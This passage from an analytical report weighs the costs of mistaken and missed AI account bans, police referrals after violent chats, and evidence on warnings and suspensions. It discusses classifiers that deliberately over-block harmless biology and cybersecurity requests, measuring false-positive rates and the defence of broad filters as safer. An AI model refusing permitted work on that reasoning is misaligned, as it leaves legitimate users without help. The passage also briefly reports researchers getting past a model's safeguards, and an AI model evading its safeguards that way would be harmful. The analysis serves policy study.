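In *Banned for no reason, terrible support*, a post on OpenAI's forum, Madbaron (2026) describes appealing a ban immediately and losing. The user believed that OpenAI had later restored everyone who had not appealed. A staff member replied that this ban came a day before the mass suspension and that specialists had reviewed it by hand, so it may have been correct. (The reply dates the mass suspension to 5 July, apparently a mistake for 5 June.) But OpenAI's support team told the user that it could not reopen a final decision, and acknowledged that this was frustrating for people whose appeals came before the wider fix. Under that rule, a wrongly suspended user who appealed quickly could end up worse off than one who waited.

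The complaints about 25 June are less clear. In *Reports of Widespread False-Positive Account Suspensions*, cucumberEl describes losing an account that day after more than three years as a subscriber and getting only automated replies to appeals. In *Pro account mistakenly banned on June 25* (2026), a subscriber suspected a link with a billing fault. OpenAI did have such a fault, but its *Small Number of Users Have Incorrectly Cancelled Subscription* (2026) concerns subscriptions and is not evidence of mistaken suspensions. At least one user who complained in late June got an account back with an apology, according to VPNLab.io's *ChatGPT is deactivating accounts without warning, even $200 Pro subscribers* (2026), a summary of press and forum reports.

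The October ban is the clearest example of a company misjudging what a user was doing. The researcher, known online as log4j, had used OpenAI's tools to reverse engineer a Samsung television (analyse its software to learn how it works). OpenAI closed the researcher's account for "Cyber Abuse" and restored it with an apology 11 days later, according to the Chinese technology outlet 新智元 in *禁令解封！拆自家电视被封号，11天后OpenAI低头道歉，Anthropic不听* (2026). OpenAI's email did not explain the error, but an OpenAI engineer had already written that such blocks were "mostly accidental and a result of difficult decision boundaries", according to Koebler's *'Reverse Engineer Anything'* (2026).

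Public evidence does not show how many of the November bans were mistaken. OpenAI gave no total and no common reason. 凤凰网's *ChatGPT突现封号风波，200美元Pro用户也遭殃* (2026), a report on a Chinese news site, describes one complaint from a user who paid $200 a month, belonged to OpenAI's access programme for cybersecurity work and logged in with a hardware key. The user suspected that connecting through VPN servers in different regions had caused the ban. Another user was told that their account was linked to a previously closed one, but denied the link.

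Some of the November bans were probably correct. 机器之心's *突发：OpenAI开始大规模封号* (2026), another Chinese report, lists resellers of API credit and people who shared accounts among the most affected users. OpenAI had also begun to limit the number of paid accounts on one device or payment card. The outlet treats these as possible causes of the bans, since OpenAI had not confirmed any.

### Hijacking alarms and linked services

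The Google case began when a developer named Noah posted that Google had banned his account while he was trying to pass an identity check for Antigravity, Google's AI coding app. Other developers concluded that they could lose their email by using Google's AI. *A Google account ban just went viral* (Sharma, 2026) reports that Google restored the account within a day and said the ban had "nothing to do with AI usage". Google's automated systems for detecting hijacked accounts had flagged his by mistake.

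Google also said that when someone breaks the rules for Gemini or Antigravity, its standard approach is to warn the user and then disable only that service, leaving the rest of the Google account open. This limits the harm of a mistaken misuse ban to the loss of an AI tool. Users can still lose access to email, photos and password resets for other services if one of Google's other detectors flags them.

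Losses can also spread without a ban on the whole account. On the same weekend, the developer Ed Andersen wrote that Google had frozen his payments account after he tried to buy fried chicken with his phone. He said the freeze stopped his advertising account, which got his YouTube channel suspended from the programme that pays creators. This was a payments problem, so it does not contradict Google's policy on AI misuse.

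Hijacking alarms make mistakes partly because legitimate owners change their habits. In *Business Compromise Detection with Agentic AI and LLM-driven Knowledge Discovery*, Palma, Kim and colleagues (2026) studied a language-model agent that investigated 397 difficult cases involving business advertising accounts at Meta. The agent gathered evidence and decided whether an intruder had taken over each account. It caught 46 of the 50 accounts that experts judged to be hijacked, but wrongly flagged 138 others.

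In 109 of those 138 false positives, the business had made a harmless change to its advertisements, its language or the countries it was targeting. The researchers sorted the errors automatically, using signals the agent had recorded, so the changes probably caused most of those 109 errors, but perhaps not all.

Palma and colleagues then kept the agent's evidence but used learned rules and probabilities to make the decision. False positives fell from 138 to 41, and the number of hijacked accounts caught fell from 46 to 33. The new method wrongly flagged 97 fewer legitimate businesses but missed 13 more hijackings, so it does less total harm if missing one hijacking is less than about 7.5 times as bad as wrongly flagging one business. Harmless changes still accounted for 32 of the 41 remaining false positives.

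These error rates come from deliberately hard cases and do not apply to ordinary accounts. But AI users also change their habits when they travel, switch languages or start a new job. A company that suspects hijacking can lock the account and let the owner prove who they are, which does less lasting harm than a ban. Google says it is greatly expanding text-message checks so that more people can restore their own accounts.

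### What users and organisations lose

A banned user's largest loss may be their work. The Chinese report on the November bans mentions saved prompts, half-finished projects and material owed to clients. A refund would cover little of this. Suppose someone who pays $200 a month loses access for 11 days, and doing their job without the tool takes an extra hour on each of eight working days. At $50 an hour, the lost time is worth $400, while the unused part of the subscription is worth about $73.

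Data can be harder to replace. Some users complained in November that they had lost notes and diaries kept in ChatGPT along with their accounts. OpenAI's ordinary export tool requires users to be logged in, according to VPNLab.io. OpenAI also accepts data requests through a privacy portal, but its help pages are unclear about whether this works after a ban. Anthropic lets many banned users export their data, which prevents much of this loss with little added safety risk.

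Users can lose money even when the company admits its mistake. The October ban cut the researcher off from about $500 of credit. The user who regained an account after the June complaints found that its paid plan had become a free one. Companies can correct these losses more easily than any others, because their billing records show what each user had paid for.

Damage to a user's reputation depends on the accusation and who learns of it. "Cyber Abuse" is a serious charge against a security researcher, whose clients have to trust them with sensitive systems. The "Child Sexualization Activity" charge against the user in the previous section could do far more damage if it became known. A ban notice is normally private, but the accusation is less likely to stay private if the company also refers the user to the police. If the notice is vague, the user cannot reassure an employer, because they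 do not know what the company thinks happened.

An organisation that uses a model internally may be able to switch its staff to another tool after a ban, but if it sells a product built on the model, one ban can interrupt service for every customer. 新浪网's *突然大规模封号，ChatGPT回应* (2026), a Chinese news article, mentions that Anthropic cut off a business with three million users overnight and, separately, banned more than 60 legitimate paid accounts at once. The article does not name the businesses or give dates, so it is weak evidence of how often such bans happen.

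### What companies and third parties lose

A mistaken ban can cost the company more than one subscription if other customers hear of it. After Noah's post, the programmer Steve Yegge said it would be months before he considered using a Google model again, and others suggested trying new Gemini models only from a throwaway account. These reactions came either before Google explained that AI use had not caused the ban or despite that explanation. They come from a few prominent developers and do not show how many customers Google lost.

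Koebler reports that some people who reverse engineer devices are leaving the big companies' models for ones they can run on their own computers. When a filter drives away legitimate experts, the company loses revenue. Safety may also suffer, because the company can't monitor the work it was trying to police once people do it with a model on their own computers.

Third parties lose when a ban or block stops work that would have helped them. Koebler describes people using AI to revive devices their manufacturers had abandoned and to remove surveillance advertising from smart televisions. A security researcher might find a flaw that affects everyone with the same device. If a ban stops the researcher from finishing the work, those people may remain exposed without knowing why.

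If the researcher can switch to an equally good model, third parties lose little beyond a delay. They lose the most when the model the researcher was banned from is much better than the alternatives, which is also when a company has the strongest reason to be careful.

### Mistaken blocks

Anthropic makes some mistaken blocks on purpose. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a "safety margin", a range of probably harmless requests that the company's classifiers block anyway. The margin gives some protection against jailbreaks, prompts that get around a model's safeguards, because a minor jailbreak may unlock only requests inside the margin and so give the user nothing dangerous. For Fable 5, Anthropic made the cybersecurity margin much larger than in any earlier launch.

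A wider safety margin does not always prevent much harm. In June 2026, Amazon researchers got past Fable 5's safeguards and had it identify several software vulnerabilities. Anthropic found that weaker models could identify the same ones, and it considered this routine defensive work. It still trained a new classifier, which blocks the technique in over 99% of cases but also flags harmless coding and debugging more often.

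By Anthropic's own account, an attacker could have got the same help elsewhere, so the share *a* of harm that the new filter prevents is close to zero for this technique. Legitimate programmers still face the extra flags. Anthropic had another reason to act, because the US government had responded to Amazon's findings with export controls that barred foreign nationals from using the model. Anthropic could not check nationality in real time, so it withdrew the model from everyone. Access returned on 1 July, after 19 days.

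Fable 5's first biology filter blocked almost all biology questions. In August, Anthropic rewrote the filter's rules to allow more harmless uses, which cut biology fallbacks by about 85% in its tests. Anthropic checked that the new version still generally caught harmful and dual-use research. If it does, about 85% of the earlier fallbacks were for requests the company now considers acceptable, so the first filter's precision was at most about 15% by the later standard.

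In *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz defends the cautious launch much as Anthropic does, arguing that without the broad filters, users would have had the weaker Opus model all the time instead of in about 5% of cases. That does not justify keeping a filter broad once a more precise one is ready, and Mowshowitz wants Anthropic to cut the rate to 1% and then 0.1%. The first filter also affected biologists far more than the average suggests, sending them back to the weaker model almost every time.

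Published figures rarely give the false positive rate separately. In its safety assessment of Fable 5.1, Anthropic reports that the model's safeguards produce fewer false positives than Fable 5's did at launch but still trigger more readily than Opus 5's. Anthropic's figure for Fable 5 at launch, which was under 5% of sessions, includes correct triggers, so it gives only an upper limit of 50 million mistakenly interrupted sessions per billion.

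The detector that Alfano and colleagues built has more exact published rates. The table applies them to a billion harmless requests, 1% of them about cybersecurity, a share made up for illustration. It uses the rate for coding sessions as the rate for ordinary requests.

| Harmless requests | Strict threshold | Looser threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 990 million ordinary | 891,000 blocked (0.09%) | 5.5 million blocked (0.56%) |
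| 10 million about cybersecurity | 200,000 blocked (2.0%) | 570,000 blocked (5.7%) |
| Total | about 1.1 million | about 6.1 million |

At the strict threshold, cybersecurity accounts for 1% of the requests but 18% of the mistaken blocks. Someone who made 100 cybersecurity requests a day would be blocked about twice a day, while most other users would seldom be blocked. If each block wasted two minutes, the total would be about 36,000 hours, as much as 1,800 mistaken bans would waste at 20 hours each.

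Small tests make such totals very uncertain. The 0.09% rate comes from three flagged sessions out of 3,217, which is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 0.02% to 0.27%. The 891,000 blocks could therefore be as few as 190,000 or as many as 2.7 million. A company that handles billions of requests needs a test with hundreds of thousands of harmless examples to know how many harmless requests its filter will block.

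### Declined payments and money-laundering alerts

Banks make similar errors, but the most common ones, such as wrongly declining a card payment, are milder than an account ban and closer to a blocked request. The customer can often pay another way, though the shop may lose the sale. Elkan's example put the bank's cost at $20, but he chose that number to illustrate a method and did not measure it.

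A money-laundering alert is closer to a flag. An analyst examines the customer's transactions, and if nothing is wrong, the customer may never hear of it. A false alert mainly takes up the analyst's time. Suppose that 19 alerts in 20 are false and each takes 20 minutes to check. The bank would spend 6 hours and 40 minutes for each real case it found, which may be reasonable. If it closed accounts on the same evidence, it would cut off 19 innocent customers for every launderer.

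A high rate of false alerts at banks therefore doesn't justify a high rate of mistaken bans at AI companies. Many widely quoted totals for declined payments and false alerts come from firms that sell detection software and benefit from large estimates. Even a reliable total would be of little use for estimating C, because losing one payment is very different from losing an account.

### Costs without a credible estimate

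There seems to be no credible public estimate of the average harm from a mistaken AI ban, which can include lost work, lost data, damaged reputations, interrupted businesses and harm to third parties. The values of C used so far, such as 20 units, are therefore assumptions that companies would need to replace with measurements.

Social media posts can reveal kinds of harm that companies do not report. For *Move Fast and Mend Things*, Rowe, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) used a language model to find about 575,000 Reddit posts describing harm from AI between January 2025 and June 2026. They sorted the posts into 12 categories and 47 subdivisions without starting from an existing list. The resulting list included harms that experts' lists had overlooked, such as distinct kinds of privacy violation.

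Such a collection cannot show how many bans are mistaken. Reddit users are younger and more often male and American than the general public, and a post does not prove that the ban was wrong. Rowe and colleagues also count automated decision-making as AI, so a complaint could be about a social platform instead of a chatbot. Their filter may miss relevant cases because they told it to exclude generic complaints about account access. In a check of 50 posts the filter selected, 70% described harm from AI.

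Companies already know the fees they withheld and the number of days each restored user was locked out, and could publish both. They could measure some other losses by surveying restored users about how many hours of work they lost, whether any data was missing and whether a client or employer found out about the ban. The survey would miss wrongly banned users who never regained access, whose losses are probably larger. Harm to third parties would be even harder to measure, since it depends on what the user would have discovered or repaired.

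## What missed offenders cost, and what a ban leaves undone

In the cost rule, H is the harm a missed offender goes on to do, and *a* is the share of that harm a ban would prevent. The two are easy to confuse because a ban seems more natural the worse the possible harm is. OpenAI banned the attacker's ChatGPT account eight months before the mass shooting at Tumbler Ridge, a small town in British Columbia, and eight people still died.

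### Tumbler Ridge

In June 2025, OpenAI's automated systems flagged an account belonging to Jesse Van Rootselaar. According to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026), these systems look for misuse, including use that may further violence. Human reviewers then had to decide whether the account had broken the usage policy and whether OpenAI should tell the police.

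OpenAI banned the account but did not refer it to police. O'Leary (2026), the company's vice president of global policy, later explained the decision in a letter to Canada's AI minister. She wrote that OpenAI, based on what it could see at the time, "did not identify credible and imminent planning" that met its threshold.

Van Rootselaar had a second ChatGPT account, which OpenAI's system for spotting returning offenders missed. Police say that on 10 February 2026 she killed her mother and stepbrother at home and then attacked the nearby school. AP reports that she killed eight people in all before killing herself, that she had a history of contact with police over her mental health, and that her motive remains unclear. About 25 others were injured. OpenAI found the second account only after police released her name, and then shared it with them.

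O'Leary's letter is dated 26 February, two days after Canadian ministers questioned the company. It says OpenAI had made its referral criteria more flexible and would refer the June 2025 account "if it were discovered today". The company also promised a direct contact for Canadian police, better detection of banned users who return, and periodic checks of the thresholds its automated systems use for violence. David Eby, the premier of British Columbia, said the news about the criteria was "cold comfort" to the families.

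The letter says that OpenAI began refining the criteria with outside experts "several months ago", so some of the changes may have come before the killings. New criteria catch only new cases unless the company also reviews old ones, and the letter does not mention reviewing earlier bans for violence.

British Columbia announced in September 2026 that it had sued OpenAI in federal court in San Francisco. Weichel (2026) notes in *B.C. sues OpenAI over deadly Tumbler Ridge mass shooting* that no court has tested the allegations.

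| | What OpenAI admits | What the province alleges |
|---|---|---|
| Review in June 2025 | It reviewed the account and banned it | The review team recommended telling the police |
| No referral | The case did not meet its threshold | Company leaders rejected the team's advice |
| Second account | Its detection system missed it | OpenAI's protections were "inadequate and unenforced" |
| Effect of a referral | It would make one under its new criteria | One phone call "could have prevented the tragedy" |

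The second row matters most for what OpenAI should change. If the company's account is complete, the criteria were too strict, and looser ones would help. If the province is right, the reviewers recognised the danger under the old criteria and their managers overruled them, which could happen again under any criteria.

Outsiders cannot judge the decision, because nobody has published the conversations. The province asked for them, and OpenAI refused. Wilkins (2026) writes in *Anthropic Reports User to the Police* that the attacker relied heavily on ChatGPT to plan the shooting, but this goes beyond what OpenAI has disclosed.

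It is also uncertain what the police would have done with a report in June 2025, eight months before the attack. They already knew of Van Rootselaar, and a report might have led them to look again or might have added little to their file.

Survivors and families have brought their own claims, 37 of them according to Global News' *Tumbler Ridge shooting survivors among 30 new plaintiffs suing OpenAI*. OpenAI has asked the court to dismiss dozens of these claims, arguing that they belong in British Columbia, where many of the witnesses and records are. That argument is about where a trial should take place and does not address the allegation that managers overruled the reviewers.

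### Why a correct ban was not enough

The existing classifier caught the account in June 2025, so a more sensitive one would not have helped. The ban was also correct under OpenAI's rules. The misses were OpenAI's decision not to tell the police, which it would now make differently, and its failure to recognise the same person behind another account.

A ban can prevent a good deal of harm if the abuser needs the tool, as when someone uses a model to write malware. But a person planning a shooting may have little need of a chatbot, and their conversations matter mainly as a warning. Closing that person's account leaves the danger in place, and the company can no longer see it.

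The term *a* can be split to show this. Let d be the share of the harm that depends on having a capable AI model, and e the chance that the banned person soon gets equivalent help, from a new account or another service. Then, roughly:

a = d(1 − e)

The values in the table are invented. The last column applies the cost rule from the opening section, p > C / (C + aH).

| Invented example | d | e | Harm prevented (a) | H, in mistaken bans | Threshold for a ban |
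|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scammer who uses AI to translate | 0.3 | 0.8 | 6% | 100 | 14% |
| Hacker who needs the strongest model | 0.8 | 0.25 | 60% | 100 | 1.6% |
| Person planning a shooting | 0.02 | 0.5 | 1% | 100,000 | 0.1% |

The ban on the person planning a shooting is the easiest of the three to justify, but it prevents the smallest share of the expected harm, only 1%. A company that considered only whether the ban was justified could close the case without doing anything about the other 99%.

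### Returning to the same service

O'Leary's letter gives no figures for how many banned users come back or how many of those OpenAI catches. Most returns probably matter little, since so many banned accounts seem to be disposable. OpenAI has promised to "prioritize identifying the highest risk offenders", which makes sense if a small number of returning users pose most of the danger.

Looking harder for returning users also produces mistaken bans. Two accounts may share a computer or a payment card because one person owns both accounts, or because their owners live together. The company also has to choose how much evidence of a link is enough for a ban, and it can reasonably accept weaker evidence when the earlier ban was for planning violence than when it was for spam.

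The effect of a ban on an offender who returns depends on how long they are out of action. Suppose a scam network needs three days to replace its accounts and would otherwise run for 300 days. A single ban prevents 1% of the harm. If the company finds and bans the network again after every ten days of activity, the scammers lose three days in every 13, or about 23% of their time. Finding the same offenders repeatedly can therefore prevent much more harm than banning them once.

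Even ordinary fraud can cost victims large sums. OpenAI estimated that the Indonesian romance scam described earlier was probably defrauding hundreds of people a month. The scammers' own messages suggested that they were taking in thousands of dollars a day, though OpenAI could not verify this. At $2,000 a day, missing such a network for a month would cost its victims about $60,000, while interrupting it for three days would save them $6,000.

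A company can limit what its model will say without having to recognise any particular user. In October 2026, OpenAI announced that ChatGPT would give all users less detail about past mass attacks and would not reconstruct how an attacker got weapons. *ChatGPT teen safety* (Constantin, 2026) reports that these limits apply whatever a user's age or reason for asking. They therefore still restrict a banned person who opens a second account, but they also restrict historians and journalists.

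### Moving to another service

Some abusers use several models at once, so a ban from one interrupts only part of their work. OpenAI banned a user who wrote pro-Russian articles for African audiences and who had asked ChatGPT for image prompts to use with Google's Gemini. The Chinese operation that tried to plan a campaign against Japan's prime minister also ran Chinese models, including DeepSeek and Qwen, on its own machines, where there was no account for an AI company to close.

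ChatGPT refused to help plan that campaign in October 2025, but this seems to have delayed the operators by two weeks at most. They still achieved little. The posts OpenAI could find had almost no engagement, and the most popular meme on one site had 108 views. By the operators' own count, social media platforms removed nearly 200 of their accounts within days.

The platforms' bans may have done more damage than the loss of ChatGPT, because an influence operation needs an audience more than it needs text. OpenAI traced six posts by different X accounts to a single batch that ChatGPT had written for Rybar, a Russian network. A post from an account with over 600,000 followers got more than 150,000 views, while one from an account with 827 followers got 57. A ChatGPT ban removes the writing tool but not the followers, so d is probably small for this kind of abuse.

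Research on social media has found similar results. *Do Platform Migrations Compromise Content Moderation?* (Horta Ribeiro et al., 2021) examined two communities that moved to their own websites after Reddit banned them. Both had fewer posts, active users and newcomers after the move, although members of one showed more signs of toxicity and radicalisation. The man Meta banned from Instagram for threatening a journalist also reached a much smaller audience elsewhere.

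These findings probably make bans by AI companies look more effective than they are. People who leave a social platform lose followers and need time to rebuild a following, but switching from ChatGPT to another chatbot involves no such loss. The exception is an abuser who needs abilities that only one or two companies' models have.

Bans can also come too late to prevent harm. In November 2025, Anthropic described an espionage campaign that it attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The attackers had used Claude against about thirty organisations and broken into a small number of them. Anthropic noticed suspicious activity in mid-September and spent ten days working out its extent, banning accounts as it identified them. It also alerted affected organisations and worked with the authorities.

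The bans stopped those accounts from doing anything more, but could not recover stolen data. Banning accounts one at a time may also have warned the attackers that an investigation was under way, another example of the conflict between speed and secrecy. Alerting victims can prevent harm that a ban does not, because an organisation that knows about an intruder can shut them out whichever model they use next.

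### Why threat reports do not show how much abuse companies miss

The false negative rate is the number of abusers a company misses divided by all the abusers on its service:

false negative rate = missed / (caught + missed)

A company's threat reports describe only the offenders it caught. OpenAI had reported disrupting more than 40 networks by October 2025. Its reports would have looked the same whether it had missed two other networks, a false negative rate of about 5%, or 360, a rate of about 90%. A longer list of cases next year could mean more abuse, better detection or a greater willingness to publish.

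The reports do contain hints of what detection misses. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes an investigation that started with some AI-generated social media posts and led to a much larger operation. The operation was built around a supposed research institute in Israel, with a website of copied academic work and an index that praised Russian "sovereignty". Without the posts, OpenAI might not have found the rest.

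Random audits work well for estimating mistaken bans but poorly for estimating missed offenders, because abuse is so rare. In the opening section's invented example, the detector misses 500 abusive accounts among nearly 100 million that it never flags. A random sample of one million unflagged accounts would contain about five of them. Checking the sample at five minutes an account would take about 83,000 hours and require reading the conversations of a great many harmless people.

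A cheaper way to estimate how many abusers a company misses is to compare two independent ways of finding them. Suppose its detector finds 60 scam networks, reports from banks and victims identify 50, and 30 are on both lists. The detector found 60% of the networks that outsiders reported. If it does equally well on all networks, the 60 it found are 60% of a total of about 100. The two lists together cover 80, so about 20 remain unknown. Biologists estimate animal populations in much the same way.

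The estimate is too low if careful abusers escape both methods, which seems likely. Even so, it would give the public more information than a list of successes.

To measure how many violent offenders it missed, a company could start from known offenders. OpenAI found Van Rootselaar's second account only because police had published her name. If it searched its records for the names of everyone charged with a serious attack, as far as the law allowed, it could report how many had accounts, how many of those it had flagged, and how many it had referred. The numbers would be small and would leave out offenders whom nobody identified, but the list of names would not depend on the company's own detectors.

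### Police referral as a second yes-or-no decision

A police referral has its own threshold, and the company can err by reporting someone who was never going to hurt anyone or by failing to report someone who was. The cost rule still applies, with different values. A referral can prevent much more of the harm than a ban because the police can visit a person, warn a potential victim or take away a gun, but a mistaken referral can also do much more damage than a mistaken ban.

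In the next invented example, a company has banned 10,000 people over violent conversations, and 20 of them will go on to attempt a serious attack.

| Invented example | Stricter criteria | Looser criteria |
|---|---|---|
| Attackers referred | 15 of 20 | 18 of 20 |
| Others referred | about 200 (2%) | about 500 (5%) |
| Precision | 7% | 3.5% |

Loosening the criteria finds three more attackers and sends the police to about 300 more people who would not have attacked anyone, or about 100 for each extra attacker. This would be easy to defend if each referral led to a short visit, but if each led to 54 days in custody, as one did in Brazil, the 100 people referred for each extra attacker would spend almost 15 years in custody in total.

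Even if precision were this low, some of the other referrals could still be justified. Some of the people referred might be stalking or threatening someone without planning an attack, and the police may have good reason to act. A fair count would have to separate these cases from those of people who were joking, writing fiction or describing thoughts they did not intend to act on.

### What the referral numbers leave out

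OpenAI made "over 200" referrals to law enforcement between July and September 2026, a little more than two a day. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, points out that the company gave nothing to compare the number with. OpenAI did not say how many users or conversations the referrals came from, which countries received them, how many led to arrests or charges, or how many it had made in earlier quarters.

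Among the missing figures, the number of users would show how rare referral is, and the number of cases that reviewers escalated would show how selective they are. Only the outcomes would help show how often a referral was right. The total does not show how many dangerous users OpenAI failed to refer.

The total suggests that voluntary referrals are now a substantial part of what OpenAI gives the authorities. In the first half of 2026, governments sent OpenAI 146 requests for the content of users' data and 28 emergency requests. The comparison is rough because one request may cover several accounts.

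OpenAI wrote that its referrals "are making a positive difference in disrupting violent plots", and linked to news reports about an arrest in Brazil and a cyberstalking case in Florida. OpenAI chose both cases itself, so they cannot show how its other referrals turned out. The Brazilian authorities released their suspect on 13 August after 54 days in detention, so they must have detained him around 20 June. That referral therefore came before the quarter OpenAI was counting.

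OpenAI plans to publish a Community Safety Report in early 2027, covering the second half of 2026, and to update it every six months. It has promised "relevant data" but has not committed to publishing referrals by country or the number of bans.

### Three arrests

The best-documented referral concerns a 25-year-old man in Florida who began telling ChatGPT about a breakup in March 2026. His messages became threats to kill his former girlfriend. According to 虎嗅网's *第一个被AI 报警抓进去的人* (2026), a Chinese article, he described waiting for her with flowers in the car park of her gym and shooting her if she refused to take him back. OpenAI's automated systems flagged the conversations, its reviewers read them, and the company told the FBI, which passed the records to the local sheriff about six days before his arrest.

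The sheriff's office had evidence beyond the chats. 凤凰网's *佛州一男子向ChatGPT描述“杀害前女友”计划，OpenAI报案了* (2026), citing USA Today, reports that officers visited the woman and found that she had kept many threatening and harassing messages from him. After she tried to block him, he had kept contacting her from new numbers. On 13 August he pleaded guilty to three felonies, including aggravated stalking and making written threats to kill. The court gave him eight years' probation and withheld a formal conviction.

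The pleas are good evidence that OpenAI was right to refer him, but they do not prove that he would have killed anyone. He told ChatGPT that he had bought several guns, though his lawyer said he owned none (박, 2026, *챗GPT에 살해 계획 털어놓은 美 남성 오픈AI 신고로 체포*). A reviewer at OpenAI could not have known which was true. The police can check such a claim, but an AI company usually cannot.

The Brazilian case is still open. Rijo, relying on a Kyrgyz news site's summary of BBC reporting, describes a 36-year-old farmer accused of spending two months of conversations discussing plans to kill his eight-year-old son and attack police officers. Küstür (2026), in *ChatGPT mesajları sonrası OpenAI FBI'ı devreye soktu*, also reports that the arrest followed a tip from OpenAI to the FBI. The man now wears an electronic tag and may not approach his son. His lawyer says he is not guilty. Until a court decides, the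 case can't count as either a plot that OpenAI stopped or a mistaken referral.

The lawyer also objects that OpenAI handed over only what the man typed, without ChatGPT's replies. The Florida records lacked the replies too. Replies can change what a message means. For example, a sentence about killing someone reads differently if it followed a prompt for the next line of a story, or if earlier replies had encouraged the user. In Florida, the woman's saved messages made up for the missing replies, but a suspect who has threatened nobody directly may have no such outside evidence, for or against them.

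Anthropic seems to make referrals too. In October 2026, police in Florida arrested a woman for allegedly telling Claude that she planned to "shoot up" a sheriff's office. She faces a felony charge, and the sheriff said she had used Claude like a "diary". Wilkins, citing a local news station, reports that Anthropic's software flagged the conversation and that an employee read it before the company contacted the police. The account rests on an arrest report, and Anthropic has not confirmed it, according to Tech Times UK's *Think Your AI Conversations Are Private?* (2026).

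### Privacy and public safety

People tell chatbots things they would not tell anyone else, and some will stop if they think the police may read them. The article by 虎嗅网 argues that fear of monitoring may lead people who need help to hide the thoughts that would show they need it. It compares the problem with the Tarasoff case, in which California's highest court held that therapists can have a duty to protect a person whom a patient threatens. Therapists have professional rules and training for deciding when to act on such a threat. US law allows an AI company to disclose a user's data voluntarily in an emergency but leaves the company to set its own standard for doing so.

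Supporters of referral can reply that even a therapist's duty of confidentiality has an exception when someone's life is in danger, and that the person under threat has no say in how the company treats the user's privacy. The woman in the Florida case did not know about the threats in the chats until the police came to her door. Banning the man from ChatGPT would not have made her safer.

Self-censorship is a problem for public safety as well as for privacy. If publicity about referrals led a third of the 20 attackers in the invented example to keep their plans to themselves, about 12 of the 20 would be found under the looser criteria, fewer than the 15 found under the stricter criteria when everyone spoke freely. Nobody seems to have measured how many dangerous people have stopped sharing their plans. The woman in Florida apparently did not know that anyone at Anthropic could read her chats,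 so many users may not have changed what they type.

The privacy objection is strongest against referrals on weak evidence, where most of the people reported are harmless, and much weaker against a referral for a detailed and repeated threat to a named person. A company can also ask the police for a welfare check, share only the parts of the conversation they need to understand the threat, and include the model's replies.

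Companies can also do things other than ban a user or contact the police. OpenAI plans to let ChatGPT end conversations in which a user seems fixated on violence, and may pause the account if this happens several times. Since July 2026 it has alerted parents with linked accounts when it closes a teenager's account over violence. In April, it announced a feature that lets adults name a trusted contact, whom the company would notify if the user may need support. A relative may know whether a threat is serious and can act without creating a police record. But the relative may also be in danger, as Van Rootselaar's mother and stepbrother were, and someone planning an attack has little reason to name a contact.

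## Whether milder sanctions prevent repeat abuse

A warning prevents harm only if the abuser behaves differently after reading it. The same is true of a timed suspension once it ends. Apparently no published study has tested whether either measure changes what people do with an AI model, so the evidence has to come from social media, search engines and banks.

### Comparisons with unsanctioned users

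The most useful studies compare users who faced a mild measure with similar users who did not. *Reconsidering Tweets* (Katsaros, Yang and Fratamico, 2021) tested a prompt that Twitter showed to people about to post an offensive reply. *Short of Suspension* (Yildirim, Nagler and colleagues) tested warnings to Twitter users that they risked suspension for hateful language. *Automated Content Moderation Increases Adherence to Community Guidelines* (Horta Ribeiro, Cheng and West, 2022) examined what Facebook users did after the platform deleted a comment for violence or incitement. *Filtering Offensive Content Changes Its Visibility but Not User Behavior* (2026) reports two trials on Nextdoor, a social network for neighbours.

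| Study | Measure | Users compared | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Katsaros and colleagues | Prompt before posting | 219,052, half of them prompted at random | 6.4% fewer offensive replies over six weeks |
| Yildirim and colleagues | One warning of suspension | 4,327, given one of six warnings or none at random | About 10% less hateful language for a week, no longer-term effect |
| Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, first offence | Deletion and a warning | About 162,000 near the deletion threshold | About half as many violations in the next week |
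| Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, repeat offence | Deletion and a 24-hour suspension | About 30,000 near the threshold | 0.11 fewer violations per user in the next week |
| *Filtering Offensive Content Changes Its Visibility but Not User Behavior* | Making offensive content less visible | 100,000 in each of two trials | No change in behaviour |

Twitter's prompt let people edit the reply, delete it or post it as written. They posted 69% of the replies unchanged, deleted 9% and revised 22%. In a sample of 100 revised replies, only 37 were less offensive than the original, and in 18 of the 100 the user had just disguised a swear word, for example with asterisks. The prompt made people slightly more polite without measurably reducing the total number of replies.

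Frequent offenders, those who went on to see five or more prompts, cancelled their reply 11% of the time at the first prompt, the same rate as people who saw only one. With each further prompt, users became more likely to post the reply unchanged.

Yildirim and colleagues tested suspension warnings on people who followed a recently suspended account and had used hateful terms in at least 3% of their tweets. Each person in the warned groups received one public tweet from an account that the researchers had set up, which had about 100 followers. An official warning from Twitter might have worked better or caused a backlash.

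The warnings that stressed the consequences of losing an account had no clear effect, although the differences between the six versions were small. Yildirim and colleagues suggest that the warnings may have worked by making people think about their language rather than by frightening them. If so, a warning would help with careless users but do little to stop someone who had planned the offence.

The Facebook study comes close to a randomised experiment. Facebook's classifier scores each comment, hides those above one threshold and deletes those above a higher one. Comments just above and just below the deletion threshold are nearly alike, so any difference in the commenters' later behaviour is probably due to the deletion and the sanction that comes with it. First offenders just below the threshold had an average of 0.23 further comments hidden or deleted over the next week. Deletion and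 a warning reduced this by 0.12.

Some of that drop happened because people commented less. In the first week, first offenders whose comments Facebook had deleted posted about a third fewer comments. By 28 days the difference in commenting was no longer statistically significant, but these users still had fewer violations.

Repeat offenders had a comment deleted and were also barred from posting for a day. No group received only one of these penalties, so the result does not show that suspensions work. Repeat offenders' later violations also fell by about as much as those of first offenders who had only received a warning. The study covers only borderline comments, so it cannot show how people respond to sanctions after making a flagrant threat.

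Hiding a comment had no measurable effect on its author's later behaviour. The Nextdoor trials also changed what people saw without changing their behaviour. An AI company that silently gives a suspected abuser a weaker model may prevent harm while the restriction lasts, but it has little reason to expect the abuser to behave better afterwards.

### Users who learn to pass the filter

These studies may make mild sanctions look more effective than they are, because the platforms' own detectors also counted the later offences. A user who learned to disguise an insult would appear to have reformed.

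*Post Guidance for Online Communities* (2024) tested a tool on Reddit that tells people while they are writing that a post breaks a community's rules. Reddit's automatic filter removed 34.9% fewer posts from users who had the tool. But among users who submitted a post, human moderators were 17.7% more likely to remove posts from those with the tool. Some had probably changed their posts just enough to get them past the filter. The second comparison is weaker than the first because the tool also affected who went on to post.

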